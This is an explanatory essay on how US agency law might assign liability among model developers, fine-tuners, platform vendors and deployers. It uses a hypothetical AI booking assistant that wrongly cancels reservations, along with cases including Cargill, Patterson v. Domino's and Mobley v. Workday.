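# Agency law and responsibility across the foundation model supply chain

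## The companies in a foundation model supply chain and the basics of agency law

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt or build products on. The company that trains it rarely supplies the whole finished product. Other companies train the model further for a particular use, host it, build software around it, and use the result with customers, job applicants or staff. When such a product harms someone, a court has to decide which of these companies must pay, and any company signing a contract with a supplier has to guess what the court would decide.

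Agency law makes one person answerable for another who acts on that person's behalf, and a company counts as a person in law. American courts developed most of its rules case by case, for clerks, brokers, lawyers and sales representatives, without software supply chains in mind. Some relationships between companies in a foundation model supply chain may be agency relationships, but others plainly are not, and in those cases an injured person needs a different legal ground for the claim.

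### One booking assistant, four companies

As a hypothetical example, a travel company runs an AI booking assistant on its website. It bought the assistant from a platform vendor, a company that hosts models or sells software built on them to other businesses. The vendor built the assistant on a model that a fine-tuner had adapted for travel bookings from a foundation model trained by a model developer. The assistant changes reservations without waiting for a clerk. One week, it wrongly cancels bookings, costing customers a total of $1 million in forfeited payments and more expensive replacements. Of the four companies, only the travel company has a contract with the customers.

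The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use. It is furthest downstream, and the model developer is furthest upstream, nearest the original training.

Each of the four companies controls something different. The model developer chooses the training data and methods, which set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer also decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones. The fine-tuner continues the training on narrower material, perhaps thousands of past exchanges between travellers and booking clerks, and so alters the weights of its own copy. The platform vendor runs the model on its servers and can filter inputs and outputs. It also writes the harness, the surrounding program that breaks a request into steps and passes commands to other software. Depending on their contract,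 either the vendor or the travel company may supply the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each customer's message. The travel company decides which customers use the assistant, whether the assistant may access the live reservation system, and whether an employee reviews a cancellation before it goes through.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a similar supply chain and concludes that control, on which agency depends, is spread across weights, prompts, filters and tools that the end user can neither see nor change. This is true of a customer typing a request, but less clearly true of a business customer with a negotiated contract, which may have considerable say over how its supplier works. The relationship between each pair of companies therefore needs to be examined separately.

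Knowledge, like control, is spread across the supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how anyone will use them. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. The business at the end of the chain understands its own use best, but it may never hear of a defect that someone upstream found months earlier, sometimes because the supplier treats the information as a trade secret.

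The wrongful cancellations could therefore have started almost anywhere in the supply chain. The foundation model may misread dates in certain formats. The fine-tuner's examples may have contained too many cancellations, or the vendor's harness may repeat a command after a slow response. The travel company may have told the assistant to "clear unconfirmed bookings" and let it do so without checks. Two of these faults might also have been harmless separately but caused the cancellations together.

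### What supply chains look like in practice

These supply chains are fairly new. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early machine-learning projects mostly stayed within one organisation, which collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Researchers and firms then began to share or buy labelled data, and later parts of the training. After 2022, general-purpose models made it cheap to build on someone else's work. The paper's example is an app that transcribes and summarises doctor's visits. One organisation trains a language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the patient data.

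They treat such a chain as a directed graph, a diagram in which each model or dataset is a point and an arrow runs from each component to whatever someone builds from it. The diagram helps show why responsibility is hard to place. Components blend, so an engineer with a fine-tuned model cannot easily separate what came from the original training from what came later. A company usually knows its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but can miss a connection further up, such as two suppliers that used the same dataset. A change upstream can also alter a product in ways that no adjustment downstream will reverse. If the developer in the booking case updates its model and the assistant begins to misbehave, the travel company may have no remedy except to change supplier.

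Hopkins and colleagues also studied what happens to explanations along a chain of models. They imagined a hiring tool whose maker must explain each rejection but cannot inspect the upstream models, so it combines an explanation of its own component with those its suppliers provide. Each explanation is an approximation with some error. For a straight chain of *d* models, they proved that the expected squared error at the bottom is at most the error at the top multiplied by a constant raised to the power *d* − 1, plus a term for errors that enter along the way. If the constant were 2, a chain of five models could multiply the original error sixteenfold. In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the assembled explanation drifted further from one made with access to the whole system as the chain grew longer and wider. They did not measure commercial products, and the constant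 for a real chain is unknown. But the problem arises because a company cannot inspect its suppliers' models, which is common, and it will cause difficulty for any court that asks a deployer why its system acted as it did.

The best picture of real chains comes from Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started from 36 large model providers, ran monthly web searches for deals and partnerships from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. After filtering, the map holds 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Some routes resemble the booking example. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. IBM rented models from OpenAI when its clients' applications needed a larger one, so at least three companies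 were involved from training to use.

Ties on the map are also concentrated. Among companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth account for about 80 per cent of the ties, and for about 85 per cent in the part that concerns models, which covers 1,204 companies. A failure in one widely used model could therefore affect many products at once. A company may also hold several positions in the chain. Microsoft appears as a buyer of models, a host and a seller of finished software, so "upstream" and "downstream" describe a company's position in a particular deal more than the company as a whole.

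Cen and colleagues checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available. Coverage is the larger weakness, since the search favours English-language pages and companies closely connected to the 36 starting companies, and it misses private deals. The data are also limited for questions of agency, because a press release may announce that one company supplies another with a model but will rarely disclose who may give instructions to whom. Those terms are usually in unpublished contracts.

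### How the law defines agency

Agency law in the United States is mostly common law, which judges make and refine as they decide cases, and it varies from state to state. Lawyers rely on summaries called Restatements, which set out the common law on a subject as numbered rules. The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars founded in 1923, publishes them. It writes them mainly for courts and aims to give the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it (American Law Institute, 2025). The second option leaves the drafters a little room to improve on the cases. A rule in a Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it. According to *Restatements*, a library guide from Gonzaga University School of Law, judges still usually give Restatements more weight than other secondary sources because eminent scholars draft them.

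Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. It arises when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to having another, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

Several of those words have technical meanings. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests ahead of its own in the matter at hand. To manifest assent is to show it outwardly, by words or conduct, so a secret intention does not count and a signed document is usually unnecessary. Control means that the principal may give instructions as the work proceeds and the agent must follow them. For control, the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires only that the principal have the "right to control"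 the work, so a company that never interferes may still be a principal.

Most commercial dealings fall outside the definition of agency. A traveller who books a hotel room tells the hotel what she wants and pays for it, but the hotel runs its own business for its own profit, so it is her supplier rather than her agent. A company that buys access to a model may be in the same position as the traveller, and telling suppliers from agents is the first real difficulty in applying agency law to the supply chain.

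### What follows when one company is another's agent

DeMott and Tan (2025) describe the relationship in terms of the agent's power to change the principal's legal position by its own acts. DeMott led the drafting of the Restatement.

Contracts are the clearest example. Suppose the travel company engages a call centre to sell hotel rooms in its name. A customer who books by telephone has a contract with the travel company, even though nobody there took the call. Under section 2.01, the call centre has actual authority to make the booking if it reasonably believes, from what the travel company has told or shown it, that the travel company wants it to. Instructions need not cover every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose employer says only, at three in the afternoon, that a document must reach an office 250 miles away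 by nine the next morning. The assistant pays a courier $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person given the same urgent and incomplete instruction could have made the same choice. Section 2.03 adds apparent authority, which protects outsiders. If the travel company leads customers to believe that the call centre may grant refunds, it must honour a refund granted to a customer who reasonably relied on that belief, even if it had privately told the call centre not to grant any.

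Agency can also make the principal liable for torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud. Under section 7.07, an employer is vicariously liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An agent counts as an employee under that section only if the principal may dictate the "manner and means" of the work, whether or not it does so in practice. Few software suppliers would fit that definition. A principal is liable in fewer situations for torts committed by agents who are not employees.

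This kind of liability extends from the agent to the principal, the party with the right to give instructions. That makes agency law difficult to use against the largest company in the chain, the model developer. If the platform vendor is the travel company's agent, the travel company may be liable for the vendor's wrongs, but this does not make the model developer liable. To hold the developer liable as a principal, an injured customer would have to show that a company downstream was acting on the developer's behalf. Agents also remain personally liable for their own negligence or fraud even when they acted within their authority, as Cheong and colleagues note, so agency gives the injured person an additional party to sue.

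The remaining effect is on the relationship between principal and agent. An agent owes its principal duties that an ordinary supplier does not. It must act loyally for the principal's benefit, keep within its authority, obey lawful instructions, take reasonable care, pass on important information and keep confidences. Under section 8.04, it must also not assist the principal's competitors while the relationship lasts. This rule conflicts with the way software companies do business, since a platform vendor normally hopes to sell the same booking assistant to every travel company in the market. Section 8.06 allows the principal to consent to such conduct after proper disclosure, and many contracts could probably supply that consent. Desai and Riedl point out that the principal, in turn, must reimburse the agent for costs, including legal costs, that arise from authorised acts.

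Agency can extend over more than one link in the supply chain. Under section 3.15, an agent with authority to do so may appoint a subagent to perform part of what the agent has agreed to do for the principal, and the agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the platform vendor were the travel company's agent, the fine-tuner might be a subagent, but it would itself have to meet the definition of agency in section 1.01. Supplying a component to an agent is not enough to make a company a subagent.

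### Other meanings of "agent"

The English judge Lord Herschell complained in 1897 that no word "is more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). The word has since gained two non-legal meanings, and both appear frequently in writing about AI.

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party relies on another whose goals differ from its own and whose conduct is hard to monitor. The resulting losses and the cost of supervision are called agency costs. This concept is much broader than the legal one. Economists treat a company's directors as agents of its shareholders, while the drafters of the Restatement deny that "true agency" exists between them. The travel company almost certainly has a principal-agent problem in the economic sense with the model developer, because it cannot see how the developer trained the model and the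 developer has many other customers to please. That does not by itself make either company the other's agent in law.

In computing, an AI agent is software that pursues goals and takes actions for a user, as the booking assistant does. Desai and Riedl distinguish this kind of agent, a tool that extends what its user can do, from a legal agent, who extends the principal's legal personality.

The booking assistant cannot be the legal agent, however independently it behaves. The Restatement's definition requires two persons who agree, and software is not a legal person and cannot consent. It also owns nothing with which to pay damages and does not fear having to pay them, so the duties and liabilities that constrain a human or corporate agent would not constrain it. The Institute expressly rules this out in a comment to section 1.04, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the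 persons who use them". Kolt observes that the comment applies only "at present" and rests on a single article, and that scholars had argued the opposite before the Institute published it. Some now propose to change the rule. Until a court or legislature does so, a cancellation by the assistant is an act by a company using a tool. The engineers and managers who built or configured that tool are agents of their own employers. It remains an open question whether any of the four companies was acting for another.

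## How to test whether one company in the chain is another's agent

Whoever claims that an agency exists has to prove it, according to the notes to California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 3705. Existence of "Agency" Relationship Disputed*. Under the same notes, a court may infer the relationship from the circumstances and the parties' conduct, so it can exist between companies that have never discussed agency. To meet the burden of proof, a customer in the booking example must choose a pair of companies, say which was the principal, and identify the task that the other was performing for it. The answer may be different for another task or if the roles are reversed.

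Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on hiring software, breaks the definition in section 1.01 into four elements. They can serve as a procedure:

1. Did the supposed principal show, by words or conduct, that it wanted the other company to act for it?
2. Does the other company act on the principal's behalf, or does it only sell to it?
3. Does the principal have a right of control over the other company's work?
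4. Did the other company accept the role?

All four answers must be yes. Between businesses that already have a contract, the second and third questions are usually the difficult ones.

### Assent, acceptance and labels

Companies that deal with each other have agreed to something, so the issue is what they agreed to. The travel company's payment for access to a model shows that it wants the service, but not that it wants the seller to represent it.

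The parties need not have used the word "agency" or wanted its legal consequences. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill, Inc.* (1981), Cargill, a large grain company, denied that it had consented to be the principal of a small business it financed. The Supreme Court of Minnesota found that Cargill had consented by directing the business to carry out its recommendations. The agent's acceptance can be just as informal. According to Chang, comment d to section 1.01 allows an agent to accept without telling the principal, so performing the requested service may be enough. But a company that does another a favour without agreeing to take direction does not become its agent.

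Many commercial contracts state that the parties are independent contractors and that neither is the other's agent. Chang explains that under section 1.02, agency depends on whether the elements of section 1.01 are present in fact, not on how the parties describe their relationship. The label "independent contractor" is a particularly poor guide because some independent contractors are agents and others are not. Lawyers are both independent contractors and agents, as the Tenth Circuit noted in *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020), a federal appeal about farm labour. They decide for themselves how to do the legal work, but they act for the client. The rest of the contract is still important evidence because it shows what each company may require of the other.

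### Supplier or agent

The Tenth Circuit explained that an agent acts in the principal's place, usually in dealings with a third party. Whether one company benefits another cannot be the test, because every supplier benefits its customers.

*Fisher v. Le Vian Corp.* (2020), a short Ninth Circuit decision that does not bind later courts, concerned an automated call promoting a sale of Le Vian's jewellery. A jewellery shop had hired a marketing firm to make the call, and Stevenson Fisher sued Le Vian over it. Part of the judges' reasoning was that the shop had no power to change Le Vian's legal rights and duties by arranging the call, even though the call might have increased Le Vian's profits. Without that power, the shop would not have been Le Vian's agent even if Le Vian had controlled it.

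The same question helps in the booking example. The travel company acquires an obligation to a guest when the call centre sells a room, but text returned by the developer's servers changes nobody's obligations until a person, or someone's software, acts on it.

A company that obtains something from one business and passes it on to another, as a platform vendor does with access to a model, is probably a supplier rather than an agent if it charges a fixed price regardless of what it paid, acts in its own name and takes title to the goods, and has an independent business in similar goods. The Supreme Court of Minnesota took these factors from the Restatement (Second) of 1958, which the American Law Institute has since replaced with the third. The fixed price is the most important factor. A vendor that charges the travel company a flat monthly fee, whatever the developer charges the vendor, looks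 like a supplier. It would look like a purchasing agent if it instead signed the developer's contract in the travel company's name, passed on the bills at cost and took a commission. Title is hard to apply to subscription software, because neither the vendor nor the travel company comes to own the model, but the other two factors are easy to apply.

It would be strange to treat every supplier as an agent, because a developer would then owe a duty of loyalty to every customer and need each one's consent to serve its competitors. The Tenth Circuit found enough evidence of agency in a case about a labour contractor, but added that it had no reason to think such contractors were agents in general. A contractor may simply have a pool of workers from which a business can choose, much as a developer may offer a range of models.

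### How much control agency requires

Agency requires only fairly modest control, as *Alfaro-Huitron* illustrates. Cervantes, a family farming business in New Mexico, signed a one-page agreement with a labour contractor, WKI, for 15 workers a day from November 2011 to March 2012. Cervantes hoped to get workers from Mexico, but the visa rules required WKI to offer the jobs to workers in the United States first, at $9.71 an hour, when the state minimum wage was $7.50. WKI hired nine people under those rules but later told the government that drought had left no work for them. None of the nine started work, and they sued Cervantes for breaking the contracts that WKI had made with them.

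The trial judge ruled for Cervantes because it had directed only the result of the recruitment, not the manner. The Tenth Circuit reversed, holding that the judge had applied the wrong test. Under section 7.07(3)(a), control over the "manner and means" of the work determines whether an agent is an employee. Instructions at the outset may be enough for agency alone. The one-page agreement specified the kind and number of workers, the work and the dates, and Cervantes knew that WKI would submit it to the government. WKI's president also testified that he would have recruited wherever a farm told him to and replaced any worker it did not want. The court held that a jury could find that WKI was an agent and sent the claim back without deciding the question itself.

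The court relied on comments to section 1.01. Under comment c, a right of control counts even if the principal never uses it, and a person may be an agent even though the principal cannot control how that person exercises professional judgement. The travel company could therefore be the vendor's principal even if it has no idea how the vendor's model reaches its outputs.

Comment f is less helpful to someone trying to prove agency. Under it, the power to give interim instructions, meaning instructions after the work has begun, distinguishes a principal from a customer that has merely bought a service. The Tenth Circuit thought evidence of such instructions useful but not essential, whereas in *Fisher* their absence counted heavily against agency.

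It can be hard to say what counts as an instruction when the product is software. If the travel company changes a setting so that the assistant asks customers to confirm each cancellation, it may only be operating a product it has bought. If it tells the vendor's staff to stop all cancellations until Monday, and the contract obliges them to obey, it is controlling the vendor. A right to end the contract is weaker evidence of agency. Principals can always revoke an agent's authority, but ordinary customers can usually cancel a service too.

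The employee test requires much closer control, and courts applying it look at the whole working relationship. New Mexico's courts consider, among other things, who supplies the tools, how much skill the work needs, whether the worker is paid by time or by the job, and how long the engagement lasts. A vendor that uses its own engineers and servers and charges by volume would rarely qualify as an employee. The distinction matters most for torts, since an agent who is not an employee can still bind its principal to a contract.

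Not every state separates the two tests this clearly. Several California decisions reviewed in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (Cal. 2014) use control over the "means and manner" of work to decide whether an agency exists at all. One of them involved a contract claim, a type of claim for which the Tenth Circuit thought minimal control was enough. The same vendor might therefore be an agent under New Mexico law but not under California law.

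### Six links in the chain

The table applies the test to six links in the chain, assuming ordinary commercial terms. The results are predictions from general agency cases, and an unusual contract could change any of them. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A developer with open weights publishes its model's weights for others to download and run.

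| Possible agent and principal | Assent and acceptance | Acting on the principal's behalf | Right of control | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer for a deployer using its model by API | To a sale of access | Rarely; it sells the same service to many customers | Over inputs and settings, but not the developer's work | Supplier |
| Developer for a deployer using its open weights | None | No | None | Not an agent |
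| Fine-tuner for the company that hired it | To a defined job | Only if it deals with others for its client | Often some during the job | Usually a non-agent contractor |
| Platform vendor for a customer whose decisions it makes | To taking over a task | Often; its decisions affect the customer's dealings with others | Disputed | Strongest candidate for agency |
| Deployer or reseller for the developer | To use or resale of the model | Rarely; it runs its own business | Usually limits on use, without a right to direct the business | Usually not an agent |
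| Developer as subagent under a platform vendor | Rarely to the customer's task | Only if it takes over part of that task | Rarely held by the customer | Usually the vendor's supplier |

A developer that serves its model by API would become the travel company's agent only if it did something beyond its normal business, such as agreeing to have its own staff run the company's refund desk and take instructions from the company's managers. An employer that runs an open-weight model itself may never have communicated with the model's publisher. Chang concludes that the two have no agency relationship, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

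The fine-tuner comes closer to being an agent than either. Its client may choose the training examples, review early versions and ask for changes, which could look like control through interim instructions. But the fine-tuner's job is normally to produce an adapted model, which does not involve representing the client to anybody. It could be an agent for a separate part of the job, such as negotiating with hotels in the client's name for the use of their booking records. That agency would cover the negotiations but not cancellations that the assistant makes months later, when the fine-tuner has finished its work.

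The "on behalf of" element is much easier to establish for a platform vendor that makes decisions. Deciding whether to cancel a customer's booking is a task the travel company would otherwise do itself, and each decision affects its contract with that customer. Chang contrasts these vendors with those that supply only a tool, such as a database that does not score or filter anyone. A federal court in California has allowed job applicants to proceed against the hiring-software company Workday on an agency theory. The main difficulty is control, because a client's power over the software may not include power over the vendor that runs it.

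Subagency has further requirements. The platform vendor must first be the travel company's agent and have authority to appoint a subagent. Permission to buy a model from any supplier probably doesn't include that authority. The developer must also have agreed to perform part of the task that the vendor took on for the travel company. If these conditions are met, the developer is in an agency relationship with both companies under the American Law Institute's section 3.15. Section 8.09 would then require it to obey the travel company's lawful instructions about the task, even if the two had no contract. Few developers that sell to the general market would accept such an arrangement, but one that supplied staff to decide disputed cancellations under the travel company's direction might have done so.

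### When a developer sets rules for companies downstream

Only the remaining link, with a deployer or reseller as the developer's agent, could make the developer liable as a principal. Suppose the developer's usage policy bans certain uses of its model and requires the travel company to tell customers they are dealing with AI. The developer can check for compliance and cut off access after a breach. These powers may look like control, because losing access could ruin a business that depends on the model.

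The first obstacle is that the travel company sells travel for its own profit and does not act for the developer when it takes or cancels a booking. The same objection usually applies to resellers. In *Fisher v. Le Vian Corp*, the judges applied a Restatement comment under which someone who buys goods and resells them acts as a principal. Le Vian's handbook required its written approval before a shop used any marketing for its brands, and the judges accepted that Le Vian had recommended automated calls and perhaps pressed the shop to use them. But they held that a right of final approval was a constraint, not a right to give interim instructions. Most usage policies of the kind just described seem to be constraints too.

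*Cargill* is the best authority on the other side. Warren Grain & Seed operated a grain elevator in a small Minnesota town, buying and storing local farmers' grain. Cargill lent it working capital from 1964, and the credit limit rose from $175,000 to $1.25 million by 1976. Warren needed Cargill's consent to spend more than $5,000 on improvements, to pay a dividend or to trade in its own stock. Cargill could inspect Warren's books, and its staff wrote in an internal memo that Warren needed "very strong paternal guidance". By the 1970s Cargill took 90 per cent of the grain that Warren sold for market and telephoned daily about Warren's finances. Cargill's head office told Warren that a regional manager would work with it day to day. When Warren collapsed in 1977, it owed Cargill $3.6 million and 86 farmers $2 million.

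The farmers sued Cargill as Warren's principal and won a jury verdict. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld it, listing nine signs of control, including the inspections, the constant recommendations, the need for approval of certain decisions, and Cargill's power to stop financing Warren. The court acknowledged that some of these are found in ordinary lending but said they had to be considered together. Under the Restatement comment that the court followed, a lender becomes a principal when it takes over the debtor's management and directs which contracts the debtor may make, "whatever the terms of the formal contract", but not when it only vetoes purchases or sales above a set amount. One of Cargill's managers had said, "We were staying in there because we wanted the grain," and the court thought it important that Cargill was not lending mainly for the interest.

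A developer's power to cut off a model is relevant under *Cargill* because it resembles the power to cut off credit, but that was only one of the nine signs of control in the case. When two grain-trade associations and a bank warned that the verdict would discourage lending to grain elevators, the court replied that Cargill's role was markedly different from ordinary bank financing. A usage policy that forbids particular uses is closer to a lender's veto than to Cargill's management of Warren. The comparison with Cargill would be much stronger if a developer paid a small deployer's running costs, placed a manager in its office to approve prices and customer contracts, and kept it in business to get the customer data.

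Franchising is a closer match in another respect, since a franchisor, like a model developer, writes one set of rules for many separate businesses. In *Patterson*, a worker at a Domino's franchise in California alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her, and she sued both Domino's and the franchisee. Domino's had detailed rules on food preparation, delivery, uniforms and grooming, and its inspectors enforced them. But the franchise's owner hired the staff, wrote the harassment policy and decided on discipline. When a Domino's representative told him to get rid of the alleged harasser, he suspended the man and investigated instead.

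The Supreme Court of California ruled for Domino's. It held that a comprehensive operating system does not by itself give a franchisor the control needed for vicarious liability. The franchisor must have kept or assumed a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the relevant day-to-day conduct of the franchisee's employees. The contract stated that there was no agency relationship. The judges called that label "not dispositive", but the evidence of how Poff ran the shop supported it.

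Askanas's *Franchisor Not Liable for Sexual Harassment Claims Asserted by Franchisee's Employee* reports that the California Supreme Court split four to three in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*. In her dissent, Justice Werdegar argued that regular inspections and the threat of default gave Domino's opportunities to force employees out. Poff, the franchisee, had testified that Domino's area leader "very strongly hinted" at problems if he did not dismiss another manager. Werdegar would have left the question of control to a trial. Her argument applies readily to a deployer that cannot operate without a developer's model, because the deployer may find it hard to refuse a suggestion from a company that can close its business.

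Two earlier franchise cases that the majority discussed suggest what to look for in a termination clause. In a 1967 case, the Arthur Murray dance company was liable when a franchised studio failed to provide lessons a customer had paid for. The contract required the studio to follow the company's general policies "as established from time to time" and let the company cancel immediately if the studio did not. In a 1992 case, the company behind 7-Eleven was not the principal of a couple who ran one of its shops. The company could end their contract only for a material breach, which the court treated as evidence that they were independent.

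A usage policy that the developer may rewrite at will and enforce by immediate suspension is more like the dance company's clause. But the dance company also controlled hiring, set minimum prices and could issue refunds at the studio's expense. A developer that can change only the rules for using its own model has much less power over how a deployer does business.

The majority noted that courts in several other states ask whether the franchisor controlled the particular conduct or aspect of the business that caused the injury. For the wrongful cancellations, the relevant conduct might be the travel company's decision to let the assistant act without an employee's review. A general ban on unlawful uses gives the developer no control over that decision, while a rule requiring human approval of every cancellation gives it some. A developer that also supervised the reviewers each day would have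 considerably more. Under the reasoning in *Patterson*, the approval rule alone would probably not be enough to establish agency, particularly if the developer imposed it on all customers to protect the model's reputation.

A reseller may still be the developer's agent for making sales. In 1970, under an express agency agreement with Cargill, Warren signed up farmers to grow a new type of wheat, using contracts that named Cargill as the other party. A reseller that signs customers to the developer's own terms in the developer's name is in much the same position. Appearances can also matter where there is no actual agency. A California court found that a franchised broker was not the actual agent of the real estate company Coldwell Banker, but it allowed a claim that the company had led the public to believe otherwise. A developer that lets a reseller call itself the developer's official representative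 risks a similar claim.

### Influence over a model and control of a company

Developers influence what downstream products do. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests shape an AI agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge. This is an economic concept about whose goals the software serves, which is a separate matter from whether one company may direct another.

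If a developer secretly trained its model to favour one hotel chain, it would have influenced a tool that the travel company uses, but it would not have gained a right to give the travel company orders. The travel company could still switch the assistant off, restrict it to answering questions or have employees make every booking, without the developer's permission. Likewise, the travel company can greatly change how the model responds to customers by writing the system prompt, but this gives it no authority over the developer's engineers.

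Cheong and colleagues find that control is spread across weights, prompts, filters and tools. Records of those components may show which company caused a particular output, but to prove that one company had a right to control another, a claimant needs evidence about the businesses themselves. This could include contract terms on instructions, messages like Cargill's memo, and testimony about what would have happened if someone had refused to comply.

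## When courts treat an AI vendor as its customer's agent

A platform vendor that makes decisions for its customers is the strongest candidate for agency in the supply chain, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on such a vendor. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that compare job applicants with a vacancy, to more than 10,000 companies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California on 21 February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that had turned him down. The court has since ruled several times on which claims may go ahead, but it has not decided whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent.

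### The July 2024 ruling

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024. He had not said whether the tools screened applicants using the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action*, 2024).

His amended complaint was more specific. Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody had read his application. He also quoted Workday's website, which advertised that the software could speed up hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

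In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this enough to let the case continue on an agency theory. Judge Rita Lin started from three federal statutes that define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other grounds), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. She held that a company is such an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally exercise. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated them to Workday.

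Using software to do the work made no difference. Judge Lin relied on *Spirt*, a 1982 appeal about an outside benefits administrator whose mortality tables led to higher retirement payments for men than for women. The administrator was liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. Judge Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that made the same calculations.

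Many software vendors would still not be agents. If an employer sorts workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider also doesn't become an agent when an employer uses email to send rejections. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

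At this stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his intentional discrimination claims because a company can know that its tool disadvantages a group and still not intend that result. She allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. These concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever the employer intended.

### Direct liability and the *Miller* defence

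People usually rely on agency law to hold a principal liable for its agent's wrong, but Mobley wants to hold the agent liable. The statutes count an agent as an employer, so an agent that discriminates is directly rather than vicariously liable. Chang points out that a claimant therefore has to meet only the definition of agency in section 1.01 of the Restatement, not the stricter employee test in section 7.07.

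This route depends on the wording of the statute. The travellers whose bookings the assistant wrongly cancelled have no statute that treats the travel company's agent as the company itself. Proving that the platform vendor was an agent might help them sue the travel company, but to sue the vendor they would need to show that it had committed a wrong of its own, such as negligence.

Workday's main defence is *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents under Title VII or the age statute. Workday argued that the phrase "any agent" only makes employers liable for their agents' acts. Judge Lin held that Workday had waived this argument by first raising it at the hearing, but she also rejected it on the merits.

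*Miller* gave two reasons for protecting supervisors from personal liability. Congress had exempted small employers, so it was unlikely to have wanted to expose individual employees. And an employer that must pay for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Judge Lin found that neither reason applied to Workday. Workday was not an individual with limited resources, and Mobley had not alleged that its customers tightly controlled it or its tools, so making Workday liable would not merely duplicate the customers' liability.

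She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers that use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what the tool was doing. If agents could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for the vendor's scheme.

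The hypothetical is a good reason not to extend *Miller* to vendors. Judge Lin's argument from the plain words of the statutes is weaker, because a supervisor is also an agent in the ordinary sense, and the *Miller* court did not treat the words "any agent" as decisive. She noted that the Ninth Circuit had not addressed agents that are separate companies. Other federal appeals courts have allowed claims against such companies. But Judge Lin is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit could still disagree with it.

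### The age collective and the 1.1 billion applications

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims may choose to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the result either went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

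Judge Lin kept to the distinction she had drawn with the spreadsheet, so someone whom Workday's software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen is not a member. Workday argued that nobody was a member, because its tools did not recommend anyone and could not reject an applicant without the employer's involvement. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The judge thought a "low" score could count as denying a recommendation, since software can take part in a decision without making it alone. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

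On 29 July 2025 the judge added applicants assessed with HiredScore, a product whose maker Workday had acquired in 2024. HR Dive reported that Workday had argued HiredScore's two AI features, Spotlight and Fetch, were separate from Candidate Skills Match. The judge put off deciding whether the algorithms differ in ways that matter.

Accounts of the collective often mention 1.1 billion applications, but Chang refers to applications processed, while the May 2025 order quotes Workday's statement that 1.1 billion "were rejected". The number comes from Workday's brief opposing the collective. Workday's sworn evidence was that customers received more than 1.1 billion applications through its recruiting product between 2020 and 2024. Its lawyers estimated the number of rejections from Mobley's figures for 2023. Subtracting 24 million job offers from 266 million applications leaves 242 million for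 that year, or roughly 1.1 billion over four and a half years.

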